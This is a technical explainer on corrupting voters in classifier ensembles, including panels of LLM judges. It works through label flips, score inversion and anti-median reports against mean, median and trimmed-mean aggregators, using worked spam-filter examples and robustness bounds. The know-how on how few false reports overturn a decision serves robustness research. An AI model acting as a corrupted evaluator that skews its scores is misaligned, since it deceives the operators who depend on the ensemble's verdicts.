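# Attacks on the voters of a classifier ensemble: label flips, Gaussian score noise and anti-median reports

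## What an ensemble of voters is and how its scores are combined

An ensemble of classifiers is a set of models that classify the same input, plus a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. Engineers build ensembles because different models make different mistakes, so the combination is often right when a single member is wrong. The members can be small image classifiers that several companies keep on their own servers, or large language models (LLMs) that grade another model's answers.

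Take one email and nine spam filters. Each filter reads the email and reports its confidence that the email is spam. The nine reports are

$$0.92,\ 0.85,\ 0.80,\ 0.74,\ 0.68,\ 0.62,\ 0.58,\ 0.45,\ 0.35.$$

The email really is spam. Seven of the nine reports are above 0.5 and their average is 0.666, so nearly any way of combining them leads to the right decision to block it. Now suppose somebody gains control of two or three filters and can change their reports before the mail server combines all nine. Whether the server still blocks the email depends on what those filters now report and on the server's rule for combining reports. A rule that works well against one kind of false report can work badly against another.

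Each filter is a *voter*, and the number it reports is its *score* $s_i$, a confidence from 0 to 1 in the positive class (here, spam). There are $n$ voters. The *hard label* $b_i$ is 1 (yes) if $s_i$ is above the *threshold*, which is 0.5 here, and 0 (no) if it is below. The *aggregator* is the rule that combines all the reports into one score or decision, and a combined score above 0.5 means a positive decision. A *corrupted voter* is one whose report an attacker has replaced, and there are $f$ of them. The others are *honest*, which only means that they report what their classifiers computed. An honest voter can still be wrong, as the filters at 0.45 and 0.35 are.

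### What the attacker controls and knows

The threat model comes from Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, who studied a server that queries models held by different owners. For each query, up to $f < n/2$ of the voters can return anything they like, provided that it is still a valid set of class probabilities, and the server does not know which voters these are. With two classes the probabilities are $(s, 1-s)$, so a single score carries everything. If $h_i$ is the score that voter $i$'s classifier computed and $s_i$ is the score that arrives, the attacker can produce any list of reports in the set

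$$\Gamma_f = \{(s_1,\dots,s_n)\in[0,1]^n : s_i = h_i \text{ for at least } n-f \text{ voters}\}.$$

Because scores are restricted to $[0,1]$, a single corrupted voter out of nine can shift the average by at most 1/9. The corrupted voters may change from one query to the next, so remembering which ones were corrupted on earlier queries does not help the server. The number of corrupted voters $f$ must be less than $n/2$, which means at most 4 out of nine. Without this bound the problem has no solution, because a corrupted majority can imitate an honest ensemble with the opposite answer.

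Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, use a milder error model. Their voters send hard labels, and one unknown voter is erroneous for a whole batch of inputs. Its label reaches the aggregator flipped with probability $\epsilon$, independently for each input. This model describes a faulty machine or a noisy channel better than an opponent. Every list of reports it can produce is also in $\Gamma_1$ (with scores of 0 and 1), so any aggregator that withstands the worst case over $\Gamma_1$ also withstands these flips.

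Voters can also report false scores when nobody is attacking. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of LLM judges that score answers on several attributes. When a judge returns malformed text, the software that reads it records a score of zero on every attribute. Across 13 judges, this happened on an average of 0.59% of samples in the HelpSteer 2 benchmark and 3.38% in HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual samples. Deliberate corruption is a concern when strangers run the judges. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) considers malicious evaluators who manipulate the scores they submit, and compares them to the "Byzantine" participants of distributed computing, who may deviate from the protocol in any way.

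How much harm an attacker can do with $f$ voters depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only a corrupted voter's own score $h_i$ can report $1 - h_i$ instead (a binary flip) or add random noise to $h_i$. An attacker who can see or estimate the honest scores can do more harm by finding their median and reporting on the other side of it. An attacker who also knows the aggregator can privately test combinations of false reports and send the most damaging one.

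Dhasade and colleagues use a coarser division into black-box and white-box attacks, where white-box means the attacker has access to the server's aggregation model. They test two black-box attacks and four white-box attacks. These labels don't always match what the attacker needs to know. One of the black-box attacks puts all of a corrupted voter's confidence on its most probable class other than the true one, so the attacker has to know the true label, which is a demanding requirement. One of the white-box attacks uses only the average of the classifiers' outputs and a precomputed table of which classes resemble each other, so an attacker could run it without knowing the aggregator.

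None of these attacks changes the email or the training of the filters, which separates them from two better-known kinds of attack, adversarial inputs and poisoned training data. An adversarial input is a slightly altered input $x'$, within some small distance of the original $x$, that makes a model change its answer. Every voter sees the same altered input, and an input crafted against one network often fools others in the ensemble too (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026, in *CEAR*). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an odd number of models keep the same answer for every small change to the input, their majority vote keeps it as well. With corrupted outputs, the input is clean and $n-f$ voters are unaffected, but the other $f$ can change their reports by any amount. Poisoned training data corrupts the classifier before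 it votes, so a voter can accurately report the output of a corrupted model. Dhasade and colleagues connect corrupted outputs to adversarial inputs by pointing out that the table of reports is the aggregator's input. Corrupting $f$ voters therefore amounts to giving the aggregator an adversarial input in which the attacker may rewrite $f$ columns of the table.

### Two sets of honest scores

The nine spam scores above are *profile A*. They are spread fairly evenly from 0.35 to 0.92, with a few near the threshold. *Profile B* has five voters at 0.95 and four at 0.40, as might happen if five filters detect a trick in the email that the other four miss. The correct label is positive in both profiles. Both are invented and small enough for a reader to check every result by hand.

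### The aggregators

The mean is the obvious place to start:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Averaging uses every score in full. When the voters' errors are independent, centred on zero and not too extreme, adding voters steadily reduces the error of the average. Many systems average scores for this reason, including the Panel of LLM Evaluators, the design that Acharya and colleagues set out to improve.

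A majority vote discards the scores and keeps only the hard labels. The decision is positive if $\sum_i b_i > n/2$ and negative if $\sum_i b_i < n/2$. Shicht and Cassuto break ties with a fair coin, though ties can't occur with an odd number of voters, such as nine.

For the next two rules, sort the scores from lowest to highest and write $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. The median for odd $n$ is the middle one, $s_{((n+1)/2)}$. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest and averages what remains:

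$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} s_{(i)} .$$

With nine voters, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean at $k = 0$ and the median at $k = 4$, and the values in between move it gradually from one to the other. Choosing $k$ requires a guess at how many voters are corrupted. If $k$ is too small, false reports can survive the trimming, and if it is too large, the rule discards scores from honest voters.

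Papers use the name "trimmed mean" for more than one rule. Acharya and colleagues describe one that drops the scores farthest from the overall mean, on whichever side they fall. In profile B the mean is 0.706, so the four scores of 0.40 are farther away (0.306) than the five of 0.95 (0.244). Dropping the four farthest scores removes every dissenter and leaves an average of 0.95. Dropping two from each end also discards four of the nine scores, but it leaves three of 0.95 and two of 0.40, which average 0.73. The calculations from here on use only the rule that trims both ends.

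The geometric median makes most sense when each voter reports a whole vector $p_i$, such as one probability per class. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports:

$$\text{geometric median} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - p_i \rVert_2 .$$

The Weiszfeld iteration finds the geometric median, starting from the mean. At each step, it weights each report by one over its distance from the current point and moves to the weighted average, until the point stops moving. A small floor under the distances keeps every weight finite.

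When each voter reports one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Moving $z$ slightly to the right increases its distance to every score on the left and decreases its distance to every score on the right by the same amount. The total distance therefore falls as long as more scores lie to the right than to the left, and it is smallest at the middle score. If each voter reports both class probabilities, $(s, 1-s)$, the result is the same, because every distance is multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$.

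With three or more classes, the two rules can give different results. Suppose three voters are each certain of a different class and report $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each class separately, is $(0,0,0)$, which is not a set of probabilities. The geometric median is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, by symmetry. Sadig and colleagues define one of their two voting rules as the geometric median of the networks' output probabilities, but when they discuss how much computation it needs, they describe an average of log-probabilities. That would be closer to a geometric mean, which is a different and far more fragile rule because a single probability near zero drags the average down.

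Last comes the weighted vote, which gives some voters more say than others:

$$\text{weighted vote} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

Equal weights give the mean. The weights can also apply to hard labels instead of scores, in which case the decision is positive when $\sum_i w_i b_i > 1/2$. Sadig and colleagues' other rule is a weighted vote on the scores. They measure each network's accuracy on noisy validation data that no network trained on, then divide it by the sum of all the networks' accuracies to get that network's weight. Other systems learn the weights from past reports or replace the formula with a trained neural network, which raises questions about how an attacker can influence what the aggregator learns.

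Without any corruption, the two profiles give these results:

| Aggregator | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.666 | 0.706 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | 0.674 | 0.714 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | 0.684 | 0.730 |
| Median (and geometric median) | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Majority vote, positive to negative | 7 to 2 | 5 to 4 |

Every aggregator classifies both inputs correctly. Profile B looks like the safer of the two by its scores, but the less safe by its votes.

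### Why the median and the majority vote always agree

For yes-or-no decisions, comparing the median score with the threshold gives the same result as a majority vote on the labels, provided that $n$ is odd and no score is exactly at the threshold.

To prove this, let $n = 2m+1$, so that the median is $s_{(m+1)}$. This is one of the reported scores, so by assumption it does not equal 0.5. If it is above 0.5, then so are the $m$ scores ranked higher, so at least $m+1$ of the $2m+1$ labels are positive, which is a majority. If it is below 0.5, then so are the $m$ scores ranked lower, so at least $m+1$ labels are negative.

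The argument does not depend on where the scores came from, so it covers corrupted reports as well as honest ones. A set of false reports overturns the thresholded median exactly when it overturns the majority vote. Replacing a majority vote with a median therefore adds no protection for a yes-or-no decision.

This fact has long been known in image processing, where a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) restates the general version, known as threshold decomposition: whether the $q$-th smallest of a set of values reaches some level $t$ depends only on how many of the values reach $t$. The circuit in *A 51.3 TOPS/W, 134.4 GOPS In-memory Binary Image Filtering in 65nm CMOS* (2021) uses this to filter black-and-white images. Instead of sorting the pixels in a window, it counts the 1s and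 outputs a 1 if they make up at least half of the window.

Real systems break these conditions. The condition on scores at the threshold matters only if the voters and the aggregator treat 0.5 differently. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and a voter counts 0.5 as a yes while the aggregator requires a score above 0.5. The vote is then 2 to 1 for positive, but the median is 0.5, so the aggregator's result is negative. With an even number of voters, the vote can tie when the median gives a clear result. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 split the vote 2 to 2, but the usual median for even $n$, the average of the two middle scores, is 0.55, which is positive.

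The two rules must also use the same threshold to agree. Suppose the server in the spam example blocks an email only when the combined score exceeds 0.7. Profile A's median is 0.68, so the server lets the email through, but a majority vote with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, because seven of the nine filters score it above 0.5. If the vote also uses 0.7, only four of the nine filters vote to block, and both rules let the email through.

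With three or more classes the equivalence fails outright. Suppose that three voters report probabilities for classes X, Y and Z as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Voter 2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Voter 3 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Two of the three voters prefer X, so X wins the majority vote, but Y has the highest coordinate-wise median score. Published experiments on image datasets with ten or a hundred classes therefore don't directly show how a majority vote would have performed, even when they report results for the median.

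Where the equivalence holds, it applies only to the decision, but many systems use the score itself. A mail server might block an email outright above 0.9 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person for review. On profile B the median is 0.95, so the server would block the email. The share of positive votes is 5/9, or about 0.56, so a server that used this share as its score would send the email for review. Which method is preferable depends on whether the five confident voters' confidence is justified.

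The usual argument for the median over the mean is its higher breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can push an aggregate arbitrarily far or to the edge of its range. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), which combines the successive predictions of a robot controller, states that one corrupted report can move an unbounded mean any distance, while the median stays within the range of the clean reports as long as fewer than half are corrupted. This guarantee limits how far the median can move, but a classifier's decision depends on the margin, the aggregate's distance from the threshold. In profile A the honest scores run from 0.35 to 0.92, so the median can stay inside their range and still fall on the wrong side of 0.5.

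## How many corrupted voters it takes to change a decision

An aggregator's breakdown point measures how many observations must be replaced before its estimate can be arbitrarily far off. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) traces the finite-sample version to work by Donoho and Huber in 1982 and 1983.

With nine observations that can be any real numbers, one bad observation can move the mean arbitrarily far, and five can do the same to the median, so their breakdown points are 1/9 and 5/9. The trimmed mean with $k=2$ drops the two lowest and two highest values, so three bad values on the same side can break it. For $n$ observations, the breakdown point is $1/n$ for the mean and $(n+1)/2n$ for the median when $n$ is odd. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives $(k+1)/n$ for the trimmed mean.

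Many papers instead quote the values for a large number of observations. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2023) lists 0 for the mean, 0.5 for the median, and $k/n$ for the trimmed mean, which is the fraction it discards at each end. Published values also differ because some papers, such as *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), report the largest fraction of corrupted observations that an estimator tolerates, which is one observation less than the fraction that breaks it.

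| Aggregator, nine voters | Smallest fraction that breaks it | Largest fraction it tolerates | Value for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | 3/9 | 2/9 | $k/n$ |
| Median | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

All three columns rank the median first and the mean last.

### Why this ranking says little about classifiers

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't move their aggregate arbitrarily far. In *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) prove a breakdown point of at least one half for a broad family of medians that includes the geometric median. They also note that when the distance between points is bounded, the breakdown point doesn't exist and the estimator always counts as robust. By that definition, even the mean of nine spam scores is robust, although two corrupted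 filters can get the email in profile A delivered.

One repair is to count an aggregator as broken when its output reaches the edge of its range. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions this option for bounded parameters, along with a debate about whether reaching the edge should count as a breakdown. For scores, this repair reverses the ranking, making the mean more robust than the trimmed mean and the median. Suppose there are nine voters, every honest score is above 0, and the attacker wants an output of exactly 0. The median reaches 0 with five zeros. The trimmed mean with $k=2$ needs seven, since all five of the scores it keeps must be zero, and the mean needs all nine.

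Neither version takes into account the 0.5 threshold, where the decision changes. In profile A the mean is 0.666, and one corrupted voter can move it by at most 1/9, or 0.111, which is not enough to change the decision. Two can move it by up to 0.222, which may be enough, even though the output is still far from 0.

The robot experiments in *Median Temporal Ensembling* also show that a robust statistic does not guarantee success at the task. In 53,704 time steps, an attacker had corrupted fewer than half of the predictions. The median stayed within the range of the clean predictions in all of these steps, while the mean left it in 81–93% of them. But when blank camera frames replaced two of every seven images, the robot's success rate at moving a can into a bin still fell from 100% to 69% with the median (51% with the mean). Without an image, the policy often proposed a wrong action that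 lay inside the clean range, so the median could not filter it out.

A more useful measure is the smallest fraction of changed observations that moves an estimate by a chosen amount $\eta$. Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define it in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, where they call the classical definition "very pessimistic". As $\eta$ grows without limit, the measure becomes the classical breakdown point. They also define the reverse quantity, the largest shift that $m$ changed observations can cause. For a yes-or-no classifier, the natural choice of $\eta$ is the margin of the honest aggregate, and only shifts towards 0.5 matter. Unlike the classical values, the resulting fraction depends on the honest scores, so it can differ from one email to the next.

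### Counting corruptions

The honest decision is positive in both profiles, so the attacker wants to push the aggregate down to 0.5 or below. Raising a score never lowers the mean, the trimmed mean or the median, so no report does more damage than a report of 0. The best scores to corrupt first are the highest, because replacing a higher score with 0 lowers the aggregate at least as much as replacing a lower one.

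For a majority vote, let $P$ be the number of honest positive votes. Corrupting a positive voter removes one of them, and corrupting a negative voter achieves nothing. The decision changes when at most $(n-1)/2$ positive votes remain, so the smallest number of corruptions is

$$f = P - \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

Profile A has seven positive votes, so changing the vote's decision takes $7-4=3$ corrupted voters. Profile B has five, so it takes $5-4=1$. The same numbers apply to the median, since for odd $n$ the median and the vote always give the same decision.

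For the mean, what counts is the sum of the scores. The honest sum is $n$ times the mean, and the attacker has to bring it down to $0.5n$. Setting a score to 0 subtracts that score from the sum. Writing $h_{(n)}$ for the highest honest score, $h_{(n-1)}$ for the next and so on, the mean fails at the first $f$ for which

$$h_{(n)} + h_{(n-1)} + \dots + h_{(n-f+1)} \;\ge\; n\,(\text{mean} - 0.5).$$

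In profile A the scores sum to 5.99, so the attacker has to remove $5.99-4.5=1.49$. The highest score, 0.92, falls short, but the top two sum to 1.77. In profile B the scores sum to 6.35, so the attacker has to remove 1.85. One score of 0.95 falls short, but two sum to 1.90, which is just enough. The attacker therefore has to corrupt two voters in either profile.

The trimmed mean looks harder, but a simple picture covers it. Sort the honest scores from lowest to highest. The trimmed mean averages a window of $n-2k$ scores in the middle of this list. When the attacker sets the top $f$ scores to 0, they leave the top of the list and reappear as zeros at the bottom, so the window now covers scores that were $f$ places lower:

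$$\text{trimmed mean after } f \text{ corruptions} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} h_{(i-f)},$$

where $h_{(j)}$ counts as 0 whenever $j \le 0$. With $k=2$ and two corruptions in profile A, the window holds 0.35, 0.45, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.68, which average 0.536. The decision survives. A third corruption moves the window onto 0, 0.35, 0.45, 0.58 and 0.62, which average 0.40, and the email gets through. The formula also covers the mean, whose window is the whole list, and the median, whose window is a single score.

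These are the aggregates after each number of corruptions:

| | $f=0$ | $f=1$ | $f=2$ | $f=3$ | Corruptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A, mean | 0.666 | 0.563 | 0.469 | 0.380 | 2 |
| Profile A, trimmed mean, $k=2$ | 0.684 | 0.614 | 0.536 | 0.400 | 3 |
| Profile A, median | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Profile B, mean | 0.706 | 0.600 | 0.494 | 0.389 | 2 |
| Profile B, trimmed mean, $k=2$ | 0.730 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.320 | 3 |
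| Profile B, median | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The median beats the mean in profile A and loses to it in profile B. The breakdown point is badly misleading in profile B, where the median has the highest breakdown point and the largest margin (0.45) but fails after a single corruption. The median there is the lowest of the five high scores, and no scores lie between 0.40 and 0.95, so moving down one place takes it to 0.40. The mean falls by about 0.1 per corruption in both profiles, regardless of where the gaps between the scores are.

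More extreme profiles widen the difference. If all nine voters report 0.55, one corruption can lower the mean to 0.489, but changing the median's decision takes five. If five voters report 1 and the other four report 0.49, the median's decision again changes after one corruption, and the mean's after three. The median is therefore harder to flip than the mean when many voters lean the same way without much confidence, and easier to flip when a narrow majority is very confident.

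In profile B, the attacker also needs more extreme reports against the mean than against the median. Against the median, the corrupted voter can report 0.49, since any score below 0.5 moves the middle score below 0.5. Anti-median attacks exploit this by using reports that don't stand out. Against the mean, the two corrupted reports can total at most 0.05, so both voters have to claim near certainty that the email is harmless.

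The table does not show that $k=2$ is always the best choice. For $k=0,1,2,3,4$, changing the decision takes 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 corruptions in profile A and 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 in profile B. (With $k=1$ in profile B, two corruptions bring the aggregate to exactly 0.5, which is not a positive decision.) In profile B, more trimming first helps and then hurts, because the window shrinks until it covers only one side of the gap. The result for $k=2$ in profile B also depends on a small difference in scores. If the four doubtful voters reported 0.38 instead of 0.40, the aggregate after two corruptions would be 0.494, and two corruptions would be enough to change the trimmed mean's decision, the same number as for the mean.

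These counts assume that the attacker chooses which voters to corrupt. An attacker who gains control of two voters at random does worse. Of the 36 possible pairs, only 10 in profile A have scores that sum to at least 1.49. In profile B both voters must come from the confident five, which also gives 10 pairs. Corrupting one voter at random overturns the median in profile B with probability 5/9.

The majority vote is in one sense the best possible rule, despite its poor result in profile B. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, compares all two-candidate voting rules that let each candidate win in exactly half of the possible combinations of votes. For odd $n$, the majority vote has the fewest combinations in which an adversary who changes $k$ votes can change the outcome. With nine voters, there are $2^9=512$ combinations. Changing one vote can overturn the 252 that split 5 to 4,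 and changing two can overturn 420. If a rule copies one particular voter, changing that voter's vote overturns the outcome in all 512. But Heilman's comparison covers only rules that use hard labels, and it counts every combination equally. The mean also uses each voter's confidence, and in profile B, one of the 252 vulnerable splits, that information keeps the decision correct after one corruption.

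### An estimate close to the honest average can pick the wrong class

Counting by hand works for one email and two classes, but Dhasade and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers a distribution of inputs and any number of classes. They start from the class that wins when the server averages all $n$ honest probability vectors, and study how often corruption can make a robust aggregator choose a different class.

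They start from a property called *robust averaging*. An aggregator has it if its output stays close to the average of the uncorrupted reports, whatever the $f$ corrupted voters send. More exactly, the squared distance may be at most a constant $\kappa$ times the variance of the uncorrupted reports. Trimming $f$ scores from each end, separately for each class, achieves this with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

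The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have the property too. It sounds like what an ensemble needs, but Dhasade and colleagues give a counterexample with three voters and three classes. In their version a small number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/6 sets the scale. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the vectors are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
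| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Honest average | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Nearby estimate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Class 1 has the highest score in the honest average, but class 2 has the highest score in the nearby estimate. The distance between the two is $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, about 0.014, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it arbitrarily small. Picking the class with the highest score is a discontinuous operation, so a guarantee about distance alone cannot ensure that the decision stays the same.

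A corrupted voter can produce exactly this estimate. If voter 3 swaps its first two numbers and reports (0.47, 0.50, 0.03), the mean of the three reports becomes (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). The coordinate-wise median changes from (0.50, 0.47, 0) to (0.47, 0.50, 0), so it also switches from class 1 to class 2. With three voters and $f=1$, the trimmed mean equals that median. The attacker changes two numbers by 0.03 each, and an outlier filter would not flag the report.

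### A bound that includes the margin

What the counterexample lacks is a comfortable lead for the winning class. Theorem 1 of Dhasade and colleagues adds it. Let the *gap* be the difference between the two highest class scores in the honest average. Let $\sigma_x$ measure how much the honest voters disagree on input $x$: it is the standard deviation of their scores for the class on which they disagree most. If the honest average almost always has a single winner, then for the trimmed mean with $k=f$

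$$\Pr[\text{corruption can change the winning class}] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\text{gap} < 2\,C\,\sigma_x\big], \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}.$$

Both probabilities are over inputs drawn from the data distribution. An input is safe from every possible set of $f$ false reports if its gap exceeds $2C\sigma_x$.

The proof adds two errors. Robust averaging keeps the trimmed mean within $\sqrt{\kappa n/(n-f)}\,\sigma_x$ of the average score of the $n-f$ uncorrupted voters. That average differs from the average of all $n$ honest scores by at most $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}\,\sigma_x$, because $f$ of them are missing. Each class score is therefore off by at most $C\sigma_x$. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker can lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time, so the order is safe only if each error is less than half the gap.

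With two classes the gap is $s-(1-s)=2s-1$, where $s$ is the honest mean. This is twice the margin, so the condition for safety reduces to margin $> C\sigma_x$. For nine voters, $C$ grows quickly with $f$:

| $f$ | $C$ | Largest $\sigma_x$ that is safe when the honest mean is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 0.019 |

With four corrupted voters, the nine honest scores would have to be almost identical for the theorem to guarantee anything.

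Both spam profiles fall well short of the margin the theorem requires. In profile A the margin of the mean is 0.166 and $\sigma_x$ is 0.176, so with $f=2$ the theorem requires a margin above 0.46. Yet corrupting two voters doesn't change the trimmed mean's decision. The worst attack leaves it at 0.536, only 0.13 below the honest mean, while the proof allows for an error of 0.46. In profile B $\sigma_x$ is 0.273, so the theorem would require a margin of 0.71, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 0.5. The bound is loose partly because the robust-averaging step allows corrupted reports to be any real numbers, even though scores must lie between 0 and 1. An input that fails the theorem's test may still be safe, so the theorem can't replace the exact counts.

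The gap and $\sigma_x$ in the formula refer to the honest scores, but a server under attack receives a mixture of honest and false ones, so it can't check whether a given email is safe by plugging the reports into the formula. A safe email is one for which the trimmed mean agrees with the honest average, so it can still be misclassified if the honest average is wrong.

Dhasade and colleagues checked the theorem's prediction on two datasets by varying how similar the voters' training data was. As the average ratio of gap to $\sigma_x$ rose, the trimmed mean's test error under attack fell, and additional corrupted voters did less harm. This fits the theorem, but some of the fall in error would have appeared without any added robustness, because voters trained on more similar data also made a more accurate ensemble when nobody was attacking. A cleaner test would count how often the attack changed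 the class chosen by the honest average, which is what the theorem bounds.

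## Binary flips: voters that report the opposite label

A flip attack makes a corrupted voter report the opposite of what it should. "Opposite" can mean more than one thing, and the damage depends on which meaning the attacker uses.

In a *hard flip*, the voter reports the opposite label with full confidence, so a filter that scores an email 0.58 reports 0 and one that scores it 0.35 reports 1. In a *score inversion*, the voter reports $1-h_i$ instead of its score $h_i$, so 0.58 becomes 0.42 and 0.35 becomes 0.65. An *always-wrong voter* has access to the correct label and reports the opposite, so it reports 0 on a spam email whatever its own classifier computed.

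Hard flips and score inversions are blind. If the classifier was wrong to begin with, the flip corrects it. The always-wrong voter never makes that mistake, but the attacker has to know the truth about every input. This is how much each attack on one voter moves the mean of nine scores when the email is spam:

| Honest score | Score inversion | Hard flip | Always-wrong voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | −0.093 | −0.102 | −0.102 |
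| 0.58 | −0.018 | −0.064 | −0.064 |
| 0.35 | +0.033 | +0.072 | −0.039 |

For score inversion the change in the mean is

$$-\frac{2}{n}\,(h_i - 0.5),$$

so nearly all of the damage comes from confident voters. A filter at 0.51 that reports 0.49 lowers the mean by 0.002. The same filter costs a majority vote one full vote, exactly as many as a filter at 0.99 would.

Some experiments instead flip the sign of a network's *logit*, the raw number that the sigmoid function turns into a score. With two classes, this inverts the score, because the sigmoid of $-z$ is one minus the sigmoid of $z$.

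### The same email, with opposite results

Profile A has seven positive votes and a mean of 0.666. Suppose the attacker inverts the two most confident filters, so that 0.92 becomes 0.08 and 0.85 becomes 0.15. The sum of the scores falls from 5.99 to 4.45 and the mean to 0.494, so a server that averages lets the spam through. A majority vote still blocks it, 5 to 4.

Suppose the attacker instead inverts the three least confident positive filters. The scores 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58 become 0.32, 0.38 and 0.42. The vote is now 4 to 5 and the spam gets through, but the sum has fallen by only 0.76 and the mean is 0.581, still well above the threshold.

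| Inverted voters in profile A | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.85 | 0.494 | 0.536 | 0.58 | 5 to 4 |
| 0.68, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.581 | 0.558 | 0.45 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.92, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.45 | 4 to 5 |

The trimmed mean classifies the first two rows correctly. In the first row, it drops the two extreme reports. In the second, it keeps two of the confident honest scores, which outweigh the less confident false ones. Inverting the three most confident filters defeats every rule in the table.

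Inverting scores is a weaker attack on the mean than reporting 0. Of the 36 pairs of filters in profile A, only one (0.92 and 0.85) brings the mean below 0.5 when inverted, whereas 10 do so when both filters report 0. An attacker who inverts three filters at random overturns the mean for 15 of the 84 possible triples and the vote for 35. In profile B, inverting a single 0.95 overturns the vote, but inverting two leaves the mean at 0.506, so the attacker needs a third to overturn the mean.

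A blind attacker can also help the ensemble. Inverting the two filters that were wrong about profile A (0.45 and 0.35) changes the vote from 7–2 to 9–0.

### What fraction of voters a flip attack needs

With nine voters, the answer depends on the particular scores, but individual scores matter less when there are very many voters. Suppose each voter is independently right with probability $p > 1/2$, and the attacker corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of them. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers, so the majority vote is right when that value is above one half and wrong when it is below.

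*Blind inversion.* An inverted voter is right when its classifier was wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$. The share of correct votes is

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p) = p - \alpha\,(2p-1),$$

and this equals one half at $\alpha = 1/2$, whatever $p$ is. The attacker has to corrupt half of the ensemble even if the voters are barely better than coin tosses.

*Always-wrong voters in random places.* Only the uncorrupted voters contribute correct votes, so the share is $(1-\alpha)\,p$. It equals one half at

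$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the attacker can see which votes are correct and flips only those, corrupting a fraction $\alpha$ of the voters lowers the share of correct votes from $p$ to $p - \alpha$, and the majority fails at $\alpha = p - 1/2$.

With $p = 0.8$ the three fractions are 50%, 37.5% and 30%. With $p = 0.6$ they are 50%, 16.7% and 10%. Each fraction is the honest majority's lead, $p - 1/2$, divided by the number of correct votes that an average corruption removes. That number is $2p-1$ for blind inversion, because inverting a wrong vote makes it correct. It is $p$ when the attacker places always-wrong voters at random, because a share $1-p$ of them replace votes that were already wrong. It is 1 when the attacker picks correct votes to corrupt.

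This also covers the faulty voter that flips each label with probability $\epsilon$, the error model of Shicht and Cassuto. Each such voter removes $\epsilon(2p-1)$ correct votes on average, so the majority fails at $\alpha = 1/(2\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 1/2$ the voter votes at random, and a large ensemble keeps the right answer until every voter is corrupted. A voter that always flips does more harm, but it is also easier to exploit because a server that has identified it can reverse its votes.

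The fractions describe a limit, but they are already clear with nine voters. If each voter has accuracy 0.8, the majority is right with the following probability.

| Corrupted voters | Blind inversion | Always-wrong, random places | Only correct votes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.852 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.655 | 0.436 |
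| 4 | 0.608 | 0.328 | 0.134 |

With three corrupted voters (33% of the ensemble, between 30% and 37.5%), only the value in the last column is below one half. With four (44%), the majority is more likely right than wrong only under blind inversion.

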